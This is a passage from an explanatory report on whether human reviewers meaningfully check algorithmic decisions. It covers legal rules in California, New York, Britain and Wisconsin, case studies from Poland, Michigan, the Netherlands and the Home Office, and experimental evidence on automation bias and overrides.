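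The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. Interviews could be particularly useful, because an investigator could ask recruiters how they use a score instead of relying on the employer's description.

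But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Applicants who never receive a notice usually have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved, so they have no reason to complain. *Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, which would mean the department chooses to rely on complaints.

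### California's privacy rules

From 1 January 2027, new California rules will apply to businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about people, including those about jobs, housing and financial services. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the rules under the state's consumer privacy law. A covered business must tell people before it uses the technology, let them opt out in certain circumstances, and explain on request how it used the technology to decide about them.

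The agency originally planned to cover many more decisions. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* describes the version that the agency's board voted to advance in November 2024, which covered technology that would execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. In ordinary usage, a credit score can substantially facilitate a loan officer's decision even if she thinks hard about the case, so employing her would not alone have exempted the bank from the rules.

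The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* generally exempted everyday software such as calculators and spreadsheets, but prohibited businesses from using it to "circumvent" the requirements. For example, a business that used spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to dismiss would still have been covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In May 2025 the agency simplified the definition after "broad criticism of the previous draft" (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The final rules dropped "substantially facilitate" and cover only tools that use personal data to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making.

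The word "substantially" might suggest that a tool doing most of the work is enough. But the rules define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement", which puts the threshold close to "solely". Human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
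- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A signature alone would fail this test. A reviewer who approves a batch of cases in seconds has not analysed anything, and one who must follow the recommendation has no authority to change it. The conditions resemble those in the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, but they are binding, and they are more specific than the British statute.

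The definition does not require evidence that the reviewer affects the outcomes. Suppose the bank trains its loan officer, gives her the whole file and authorises her to depart from the score, and she follows the software's recommendation in every case for a year. If she has stopped reading carefully, she no longer meets the condition that she analyse the information, but the bank's written procedures have not changed. It is also unclear whether a reviewer really has authority if her managers penalise her for using it, as naviHealth's staff said theirs did.

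New York's definition depends mainly on how much weight the score gets, while California's depends on what the reviewer does. A recruiter who reviews carefully but gives the score more weight than anything else is therefore using a covered tool in New York, but in California her review would take the decision outside the rules.

#### The arguments over the narrower text

Businesses can reasonably argue that a law on automated decisions should not cover every decision in which a person consults a score. If a qualified person has examined the case and could have decided otherwise, the applicant already has much of what an opt-out is meant to provide. The narrower rule also gives businesses a reason to train their reviewers and give them authority. Under the November 2024 draft, a business might have owed the same duties no matter how good its reviewers were.

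Employers' lawyers have noticed the incentive. National Law Review tells readers that an organisation can use these technologies and "avoid the burdensome compliance activities" if it has enough human involvement. A business that followed this ordinary legal advice by appointing real reviewers would be doing what the rule encourages, but the advice would also appeal to a business that wanted a reviewer only on paper.

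One commenter told the California Privacy Protection Agency that removing references to artificial intelligence "could create a loophole", because companies might claim that their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed, saying that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That answers this particular concern well, because the exemption depends on having a human reviewer, whatever the business calls its software.

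For workers, the more serious objection is the one Khan raised about state employment bills, that even a cursory review can free an employer from its duties. California's three conditions partly answer it, since a cursory review does not meet them. But a dismissed worker cannot easily find out how closely anyone looked. If her employer decides that its review qualifies, these rules neither require it to tell her that software was involved nor entitle her to an explanation. Unlike these rules, SB 947, a separate California measure, addresses the review itself.

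The agency could ask businesses for records showing what their reviewers opened, how long they spent and how often they disagreed with the software. Without such records, it would have to rely on each business's own description of its reviewers, as the Amsterdam district court did when it first ruled on Uber.

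## Officials who may depart from the algorithm but rarely do

Legislators set officials' powers and often deliberately leave room for judgment, whereas banks and insurers mostly decide for themselves what their reviewers may do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* explains that welfare officers and judges are expected to treat everyone alike while also responding to the particular case, and that these aims conflict. Governments adopt algorithms partly to make decisions more consistent, and keep an official in the process to preserve judgment.

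Whether human review works depends on whether officials have discretion in practice as well as in law. An official has discretion in law if the rules allow her to reach a different result from the software's. She has it in practice only if she also knows enough to disagree, has the time, and won't get into trouble for it. An agency can usually prove discretion in law by producing a manual. Discretion in practice is harder to prove, and the override rate alone is not enough to prove it.

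### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but they lost access to the regular training and employment programmes and had almost no alternatives.

The law gave clerks plenty of discretion. Parliament required help to be appropriate to a person's needs, and a ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider without weighting them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compares these rules with the software, which used 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, and the clerk answered the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. The software gave each answer up to eight points, combined the points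 in a formula and compared the result with fixed boundaries to recommend a profile. The clerk could then accept the profile or change it, but only a change required a justification.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that clerks changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early figures of just under 1%. The main reason was that clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared their supervisors' reaction if somebody later questioned a decision.

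Neither reason suggests that clerks trusted the software. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Those answers came from offices, so they do not prove that individual clerks accepted results they thought were wrong, but they make it hard to read the low override rate as a sign of satisfaction.

The rate also understates the clerks' resistance, because some chose answers during the interview that would lead the software to the profile they wanted, and so had no need to override it. Practice varied between offices. In many areas, according to AlgorithmWatch, staff treated the computer's result as final, while elsewhere they treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

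Ministry documents show that its staff adjusted the profiling formula until it put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. They later changed the target to 70% and 15%. They did no statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed, so the profiles largely reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, and a clerk who took a profile as an assessment of the person in front of her was mistaken. The ministry told neither parliament nor the public about these targets, and it kept the scoring rules secret on the grounds that people would cheat. A court eventually ordered it to disclose them to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group.

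In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than a minister, should have specified which data the software could use, and the government abolished profiling the following year. The clerks' deference to the software was not the reason profiling ended.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made some fraud findings by software alone and others with a person involved, so its figures allow a comparison that Poland's do not. Its system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports and sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer in time, the software could find that they had committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, in addition to repayment.

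The agency later reviewed its own findings, with these results:

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of part of the first group put its error rate at 93%, the figure most often quoted. These numbers deserve more trust than a claimant's allegation because the agency was admitting its own mistakes.

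The officials probably helped, but the table does not show how much. The agency did not assign cases to officials at random, so the ones they received may have differed from the rest. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look at the file. Even in this group, the agency wrongly accused people in almost 10,000 cases, all of which would have satisfied a law requiring only that a person be involved.

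### Unexplained flags in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. An official then checked the high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official received no information about why an application had scored high.

This left the official's legal powers intact but made it much harder to use them well. She could look for mistakes in the file, but could not tell whether the model had flagged it for a sensible reason. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found to be unlawful and discriminatory. The official might have objected if she had seen that nationality contributed to a high score, but because she saw only the flag, she could easily assume that something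 was wrong with the application.

The model was only one cause of the benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. Until 2019 the authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a small error or a missing payment could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. Even an official who checked a file carefully could have ruined a family by applying that rule.

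In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government removed the human check. Welfare staff used to investigate when a person's reported income did not match tax records. From 2015 the department increasingly relied on software that spread annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, and it left recipients to disprove the resulting debts. In 2017 a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the averaging continued until late 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. Robodebt is strong evidence of what can happen without reviewers, but it does not show how often reviewers defer to an algorithm.

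### The Home Office's prioritisation tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help officials choose which case to work on next. It applies rules to case records and recommends an action for a caseworker to consider. According to the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*, the tool manages the cases of roughly 41,000 people facing possible removal from the country.

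The campaign group Privacy International spent a year seeking documents about IPIC under freedom of information law. *Automating the hostile environment*, which it published in October 2024, found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asked what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations when that was so much less work.

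In its answer to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information and data protection law, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations. It also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). After accepting a recommendation, a member of staff must still enter the action in the main casework system before it takes effect.

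If the department is right about targets, its caseworkers have more freedom than the staff at naviHealth, whose managers measured them against the software's predictions. Asking for reasons only when someone disagrees can also be innocent, since those reasons show where the rules need correcting. But clerks using Poland's software were also asked for reasons only when they disagreed, and they rarely departed from its result. The Home Office's answer gives no override rate for IPIC, so it does not show whether caseworkers reject its recommendations, as they are encouraged to do.

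The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International says training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The Home Office says IPIC suggests only which case a caseworker should move forward, never whether to grant an application or bail. Even on the department's account, the tool affects whose removal an official considers first.

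The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description after reading the material it had withheld. However, he was deciding whether the department could keep that material secret, and he allowed it to do so because disclosure might help people evade immigration controls. He did not examine a sample of cases to see how caseworkers had used the tool, and his notice is not a ruling under data protection law.

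In August 2025 Privacy International made a data protection complaint to the same regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which uses a "harm score" to help decide how long a person on immigration bail must wear a GPS ankle tag. Officials used the second tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the complaint accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. According to Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, some of the decisions may be solely automated. The Commissioner has been investigating these allegations.

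*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, observed that public bodies have the same incentive as companies to keep their decisions outside Article 22. Since Britain rewrote the rules, that incentive has been strongest for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which both tools process, according to the complaint. But nothing disclosed about IPIC shows that the Home Office added its caseworkers to escape the law.

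### What parliamentary committees heard

Parliamentary inquiries have produced more evidence about the pressures on officials than about how often they defer to software. In 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology Rules?*, a report on algorithms in policing and criminal justice. Its chair, Baroness Hamwee, said members had a strong impression that public bodies were using these tools without questioning whether the results were justified. She compared this with the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict innocent branch managers. The committee's conclusion was a judgment based on evidence from police, academics, technology companies and others, not a measurement of officials' behaviour.

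In 2020 the Dutch parliament's inquiry into the benefits scandal, which could question witnesses under oath, heard from Sandra Palmen, a former legal adviser to the benefits authority. She had written a memo in 2017 saying that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Her testimony is good evidence that an official could disagree inside the authority without changing anything. However, her memo was about a fraud investigation and the treatment of the parents caught up in it, so her testimony is weak evidence that officials deferred to the risk model.

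British MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer helped the campaign group Open Rights Group investigate how officials use AI in asylum cases. The group's report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, covers one tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. Home Office specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This quality-control figure does not show how many caseworkers read the original interview. But if a caseworker relies on the summary alone, she may not notice what it omits, even if she is free to disagree with it.

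### Three legal tests of an official's reasoning

When someone challenges an official's decision in the English courts, the judge asks whether the official had the power to make it and went about it lawfully, but not usually whether it was the best decision. Two of the established tests suit cases in which an official has followed software, and an American court has developed another test for sentencing.

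#### Fettering discretion

When parliament gives an official discretion, the official must not give it up by following a rigid policy. This rule against fettering discretion long predates algorithms.

The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, concerned a numerical cut-off much like the bank's 600-point score. The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld the refusal. It said a ministry handling many applications could adopt a precise policy, as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

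An official may not simply adopt somebody else's decision either. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, also decided in 1970, the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. An agency that told its staff always to follow a score could be challenged on much the same ground.

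The test works best when there is direct evidence of rigidity, such as an instruction not to depart from the software. Statistics can also help to show it. In a 1995 case, *ex parte Collymore*, the High Court held that Warwickshire County Council had applied its policy on student grants too rigidly, after none of about 300 appeals over three years had succeeded.

But fettering is hard to prove against an agency whose staff occasionally disagree with the software. If Poland's system had operated in England, the government could have cited the clerks' rare corrections as proof that clerks were free to depart from the algorithm. The test also cannot easily identify an official who considers each case briefly and sincerely concludes that the computer must be right.

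#### The *Tameside* duty to inquire

The second test concerns what the official knew. It comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about school reform in Tameside, which established that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the question before them. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this duty as part of the requirement that public decisions be rational. Courts therefore give officials wide latitude, and normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

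Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guidance for councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they were. Under English law, a Dutch official who received an unexplained flag would have been in that position. So might a Home Office caseworker who relied on an interview summary without checking it against the interview. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) says the asylum tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The opinion is advocacy by lawyers for a campaign group, not a court ruling.

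How much inquiry a court expects depends on the decision. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants than lawyers had thought. A stricter duty would make it riskier to rely on a recommendation alone. It would also reduce the time saved by automation. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a Supreme Court judge's lecture to government lawyers, began with the "huge efficiency savings" that digital government could bring, which would shrink if caseworkers had to reread everything the software had processed.

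The *Tameside* duty is useful against an official who lacked essential information. It is much less useful against one who had the whole file on her screen but did not think about it, because she may have seen everything the law required and still deferred to the score.

Both tests also depend on whether the affected person learns that software was involved and obtains the records. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has taken on a project about automated decisions by public bodies.

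#### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known US ruling on an official's use of a score came from Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after the police linked him to a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores properly because the software's developer kept its method secret.

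In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores but not to treat them as determinative. It required a written warning about the software's limitations and told judges to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. Loomis lost, partly because the trial judge had said after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

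This test can identify a judge who admits that the score decided the matter, or who cannot name anything else to justify the sentence. Most criminal cases involve other factors, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, so a judge can usually pass it. The test is much worse at detecting whether the score changed how the judge weighed those factors. A judge who has seen a high-risk score may sincerely but wrongly believe that the sentence would have been the same without it.

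The SCHUFA ruling also depended on whether a score played a determining role. The German court that referred that case had looked at how lenders generally responded to low scores. Comparing a judge's sentences for similar offenders with high and low scores would provide similar evidence, but Wisconsin's court did not require that comparison and relied largely on the judge's account of his own reasoning.

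## The critics' argument and the evidence for each premise

Researchers use experiments to study how automated recommendations affect people's decisions, because nobody can repeat a real sentencing hearing without the risk score to see whether the judge would have decided differently. They give recommendations to some people and not others, or plant mistakes in the recommendations and count how many people notice. Since about 2019, scholars have developed a general argument against relying on human reviewers, and the results of these experiments are its main evidence.

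The argument has five premises:

1. The law ties protection to human involvement. Ben Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), warned of "quasi-automation", in which software runs the whole process and a person is there only as a rubber stamp.
2. Adding a nominal reviewer is cheap. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls restrictions on solely automated decisions "easily avoidable" because, read literally, they let any nominal involvement suffice.
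3. Reviewers usually fail to correct the machine. This is Green's central claim. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), add that legislators often insert a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without asking how the two will work together.
4. So the legal status of the decision changes while its substance does not. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, in *Strange Loops* (2019), separate the question of whether a human appears to be deciding from whether one actually is.
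5. Blame moves to the reviewer, who becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Critics mean two different things when they say that reviewers fail to correct the software. If they mean only nominal reviewers, the claim is true by definition and needs no experiments, and a law could respond by requiring meaningful review. Green argues more broadly that even reviewers who have the authority to disagree and sincerely want to do the job well can't reliably tell when the software is wrong. If he is right, a stricter legal definition of review will not solve the problem.

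### Protection that depends on a person, and what the person costs

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The link between protection and human involvement is well documented, at least for the public sector. Legislators can avoid that link, however, as France did with its 1978 rule for courts.

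As Cigna's batch denials showed, a signature can cost almost nothing, while a proper review may cost as much as the claim itself.

This difference may grow as software improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate people to oversee it properly. When failures are rare and unpredictable, a reviewer who never opens a file will look as good as a careful one for months. An employer that wants real scrutiny has to pay for attention it can hardly observe, while the cost of getting a signature stays the same.

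Deployers sometimes have their own reasons to pay for careful review. A bank loses money if its software approves a borrower who never repays, so it will want someone to catch that mistake. It loses much less if the software refuses an applicant who would have repaid, which is the mistake that laws on automated decisions are mostly meant to prevent.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

#### Predictions about defendants

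In one of the early experiments on this question, published in 2019, Green and his colleague Yiling Chen asked online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the algorithm was, and seeing the score led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

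These participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence about judges. But Green also cites research from real courts and police forces. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode the software's recommendations, typically to detain people it had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police officers in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, believing its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

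The judges frequently overrode the software and the police overrode it too rarely, so people do not always obey it. Neither group was good at telling which outputs to reject.

#### Biased hiring advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would resist racially biased AI recommendations. The researchers recruited 528 Americans online and gave them up to four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's advice and based its "moderate" bias on preferences they had measured in real language models.

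For high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst, the results were as follows:

| Simulated advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
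| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and reduced severe bias only a little. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. People who called the recommendations poor were still swayed by some of them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

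The study's design made the AI's biased recommendations hard to resist. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. Each person also saw only one set of recommendations at each level of bias, which is too few to reveal a pattern. Wilson and colleagues therefore showed that a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time, as many real reviewers do, is unlikely to notice discrimination that becomes visible only across many shortlists. Their results don't show that people will accept an obviously bad candidate.

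*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

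About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally often. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Yet the generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, those using the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women.

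Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. These professionals rejected much of the advice they received but still absorbed its bias, so frequent disagreement does not prove that human review works. The explicit warning did not stop them from absorbing the bias, which is a reason to doubt that the written warning Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for COMPAS scores is effective. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

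In interviews afterwards, some participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions about when to override the AI. A company can't reasonably expect its reviewers to work this out without them.

#### Officials who treated software like any other adviser

One set of experiments counts against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They ran the experiment three times, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and never found that participants deferred more to the algorithm.

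In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this tendency. The researchers suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

This finding weakens the case that automation bias is the explanation. It weakens the critics' argument less, because that argument requires only that reviewers fail to correct mistakes, whatever the reason. Jay Ken Iinuma, the Aetna doctor who never read patients' records, relied on nurses in much the same way.

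#### Explanations that persuade

A common proposal is to show reviewers the software's reasons so that they can spot bad ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard-led study, tested this on real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the study, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 health projects should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, while others saw a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, with or without a written rationale.

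People who saw the AI's recommendations rejected projects 9 percentage points more often than people who didn't. On matters of opinion, they followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Screeners who made more mouse clicks when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it. Looking closely may have made them sceptical, or they may have looked closely because they already had doubts.

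A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but the rationales increased agreement without further improving quality. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Screeners who read a rationale were more willing to reject projects that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

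These results support part of the critics' case and contradict another part. The rationales discouraged people from checking, which weakens the case for laws that treat an explanation as a safeguard for the reviewer. But people made better decisions with recommendations that came without rationales than they did working alone. That comparison does not establish that the screeners improved on the software.

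Other recent work also casts doubt on explanations. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports an August study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations when primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment its writers ran, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice even after being told how the algorithm worked.

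An explanation can help when it reveals something the reviewer cares about. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI was penalising non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though its advice maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because the avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics.

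#### Planted mistakes

Experiments with planted errors measure detection most directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

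A reviewer who catches 44% of mistakes is clearly not nominal, but the false alarms matter more than they seem to. If a system made 1,000 decisions and got 50 of them wrong, a reviewer with the same rates would catch 22 of the mistakes and object to 95 of the 950 correct decisions. If each objection reversed the decision, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 123.

This arithmetic partly explains why Green finds that overrides often make things worse. It also suggests a limit to his claim, because the result depends on the system's accuracy. If the software got 400 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would catch 176 mistakes and introduce only 60. An objection can also lead to a second look instead of an automatic reversal, which would remove some false alarms.

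#### Where people caught the mistakes

The best evidence against the critics comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. Since August 2016, software has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children, based on government records. If the software gives a case its highest risk flag, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

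For a time, a technical fault caused the software to read some records as zero and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, although overruling a flag took extra effort.

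Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range.

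De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had heard the call themselves, could open the underlying records, and had learned the job before the software arrived. New staff may lack that last advantage. Many of the errors were small, and a "correct" score was what the model would have produced without the fault, not a measure of whether a child was in danger. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases flagged by mistake. But because these were trained people making serious decisions, the study is better evidence about officials than an online experiment with invented cases.

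Software can also help a person carry out a review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court cases in which a creditor may win because the debtor never responded, and someone must check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the documents, people were about 5 percentage points more accurate, took over a quarter less time, and made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt balance. A citation is easier to verify than a prediction about how someone will behave, because the reviewer can read the cited page.

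Green acknowledges the Allegheny findings but regards them as an exception. The newer evidence supports a weaker claim than his. Reviewers miss many errors, often most of them, and biased advice affects even people who distrust it. But reviewers do catch some errors, and they seem to do so more often when they have information missing from the software's output.

### When a signature changes the legal status

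Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser used the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for the appearance that a person is in charge of a system when nobody is. They named it after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter sound on a phone's camera. An applicant who sees a doctor's name on a decision letter reasonably assumes that the doctor made the decision. She may then complain about the doctor's judgment and never ask how the software works.

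The hiring experiment shows that human involvement may change the substance of a decision very little, since it did nothing to remove the AI's moderate bias. Yet under New York City's rules, an employer could keep such a tool outside the law by saying that its recruiters gave other factors equal weight. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports that Kyra Wilson, the experiment's lead author, had already warned that this exemption could make selection more biased, because people sometimes trust a technology's decision more than a human's.

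But a nominal reviewer doesn't always change a decision's legal status. Token involvement does not count under the European regulators' guidelines, the British statute or California's rules, so the critics' conclusion is legally wrong in those places. It can still be right in practice, because somebody first has to challenge the review, and three of the Uber drivers won only on appeal, two years after losing.

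The conclusion also has little force against laws that apply however much a person contributes.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, who studied accidents including the loss of Air France Flight 447, argued that human operators of complex technology similarly absorb the blame for failures over which they had limited control, protecting the system and the organisation that built it.

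Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to give officers such an unreliable tool.

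Austria's employment service promoted its jobseeker software as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to the software's limitations, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for advisers to review. An agency that makes both claims can credit the software for good results and shift responsibility for bad ones to its staff.

There is less evidence for this premise than for the others. The drivers and patients in the cases against Uber, Cigna and UnitedHealth sued the companies, not the employees who approved the decisions. Organisations may still blame reviewers internally, where outsiders rarely see it. If they do, reviewers like the clerks in Poland, who had to justify changing the software's result but not accepting it, have another reason to agree with the software.

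### Objections to the conclusion

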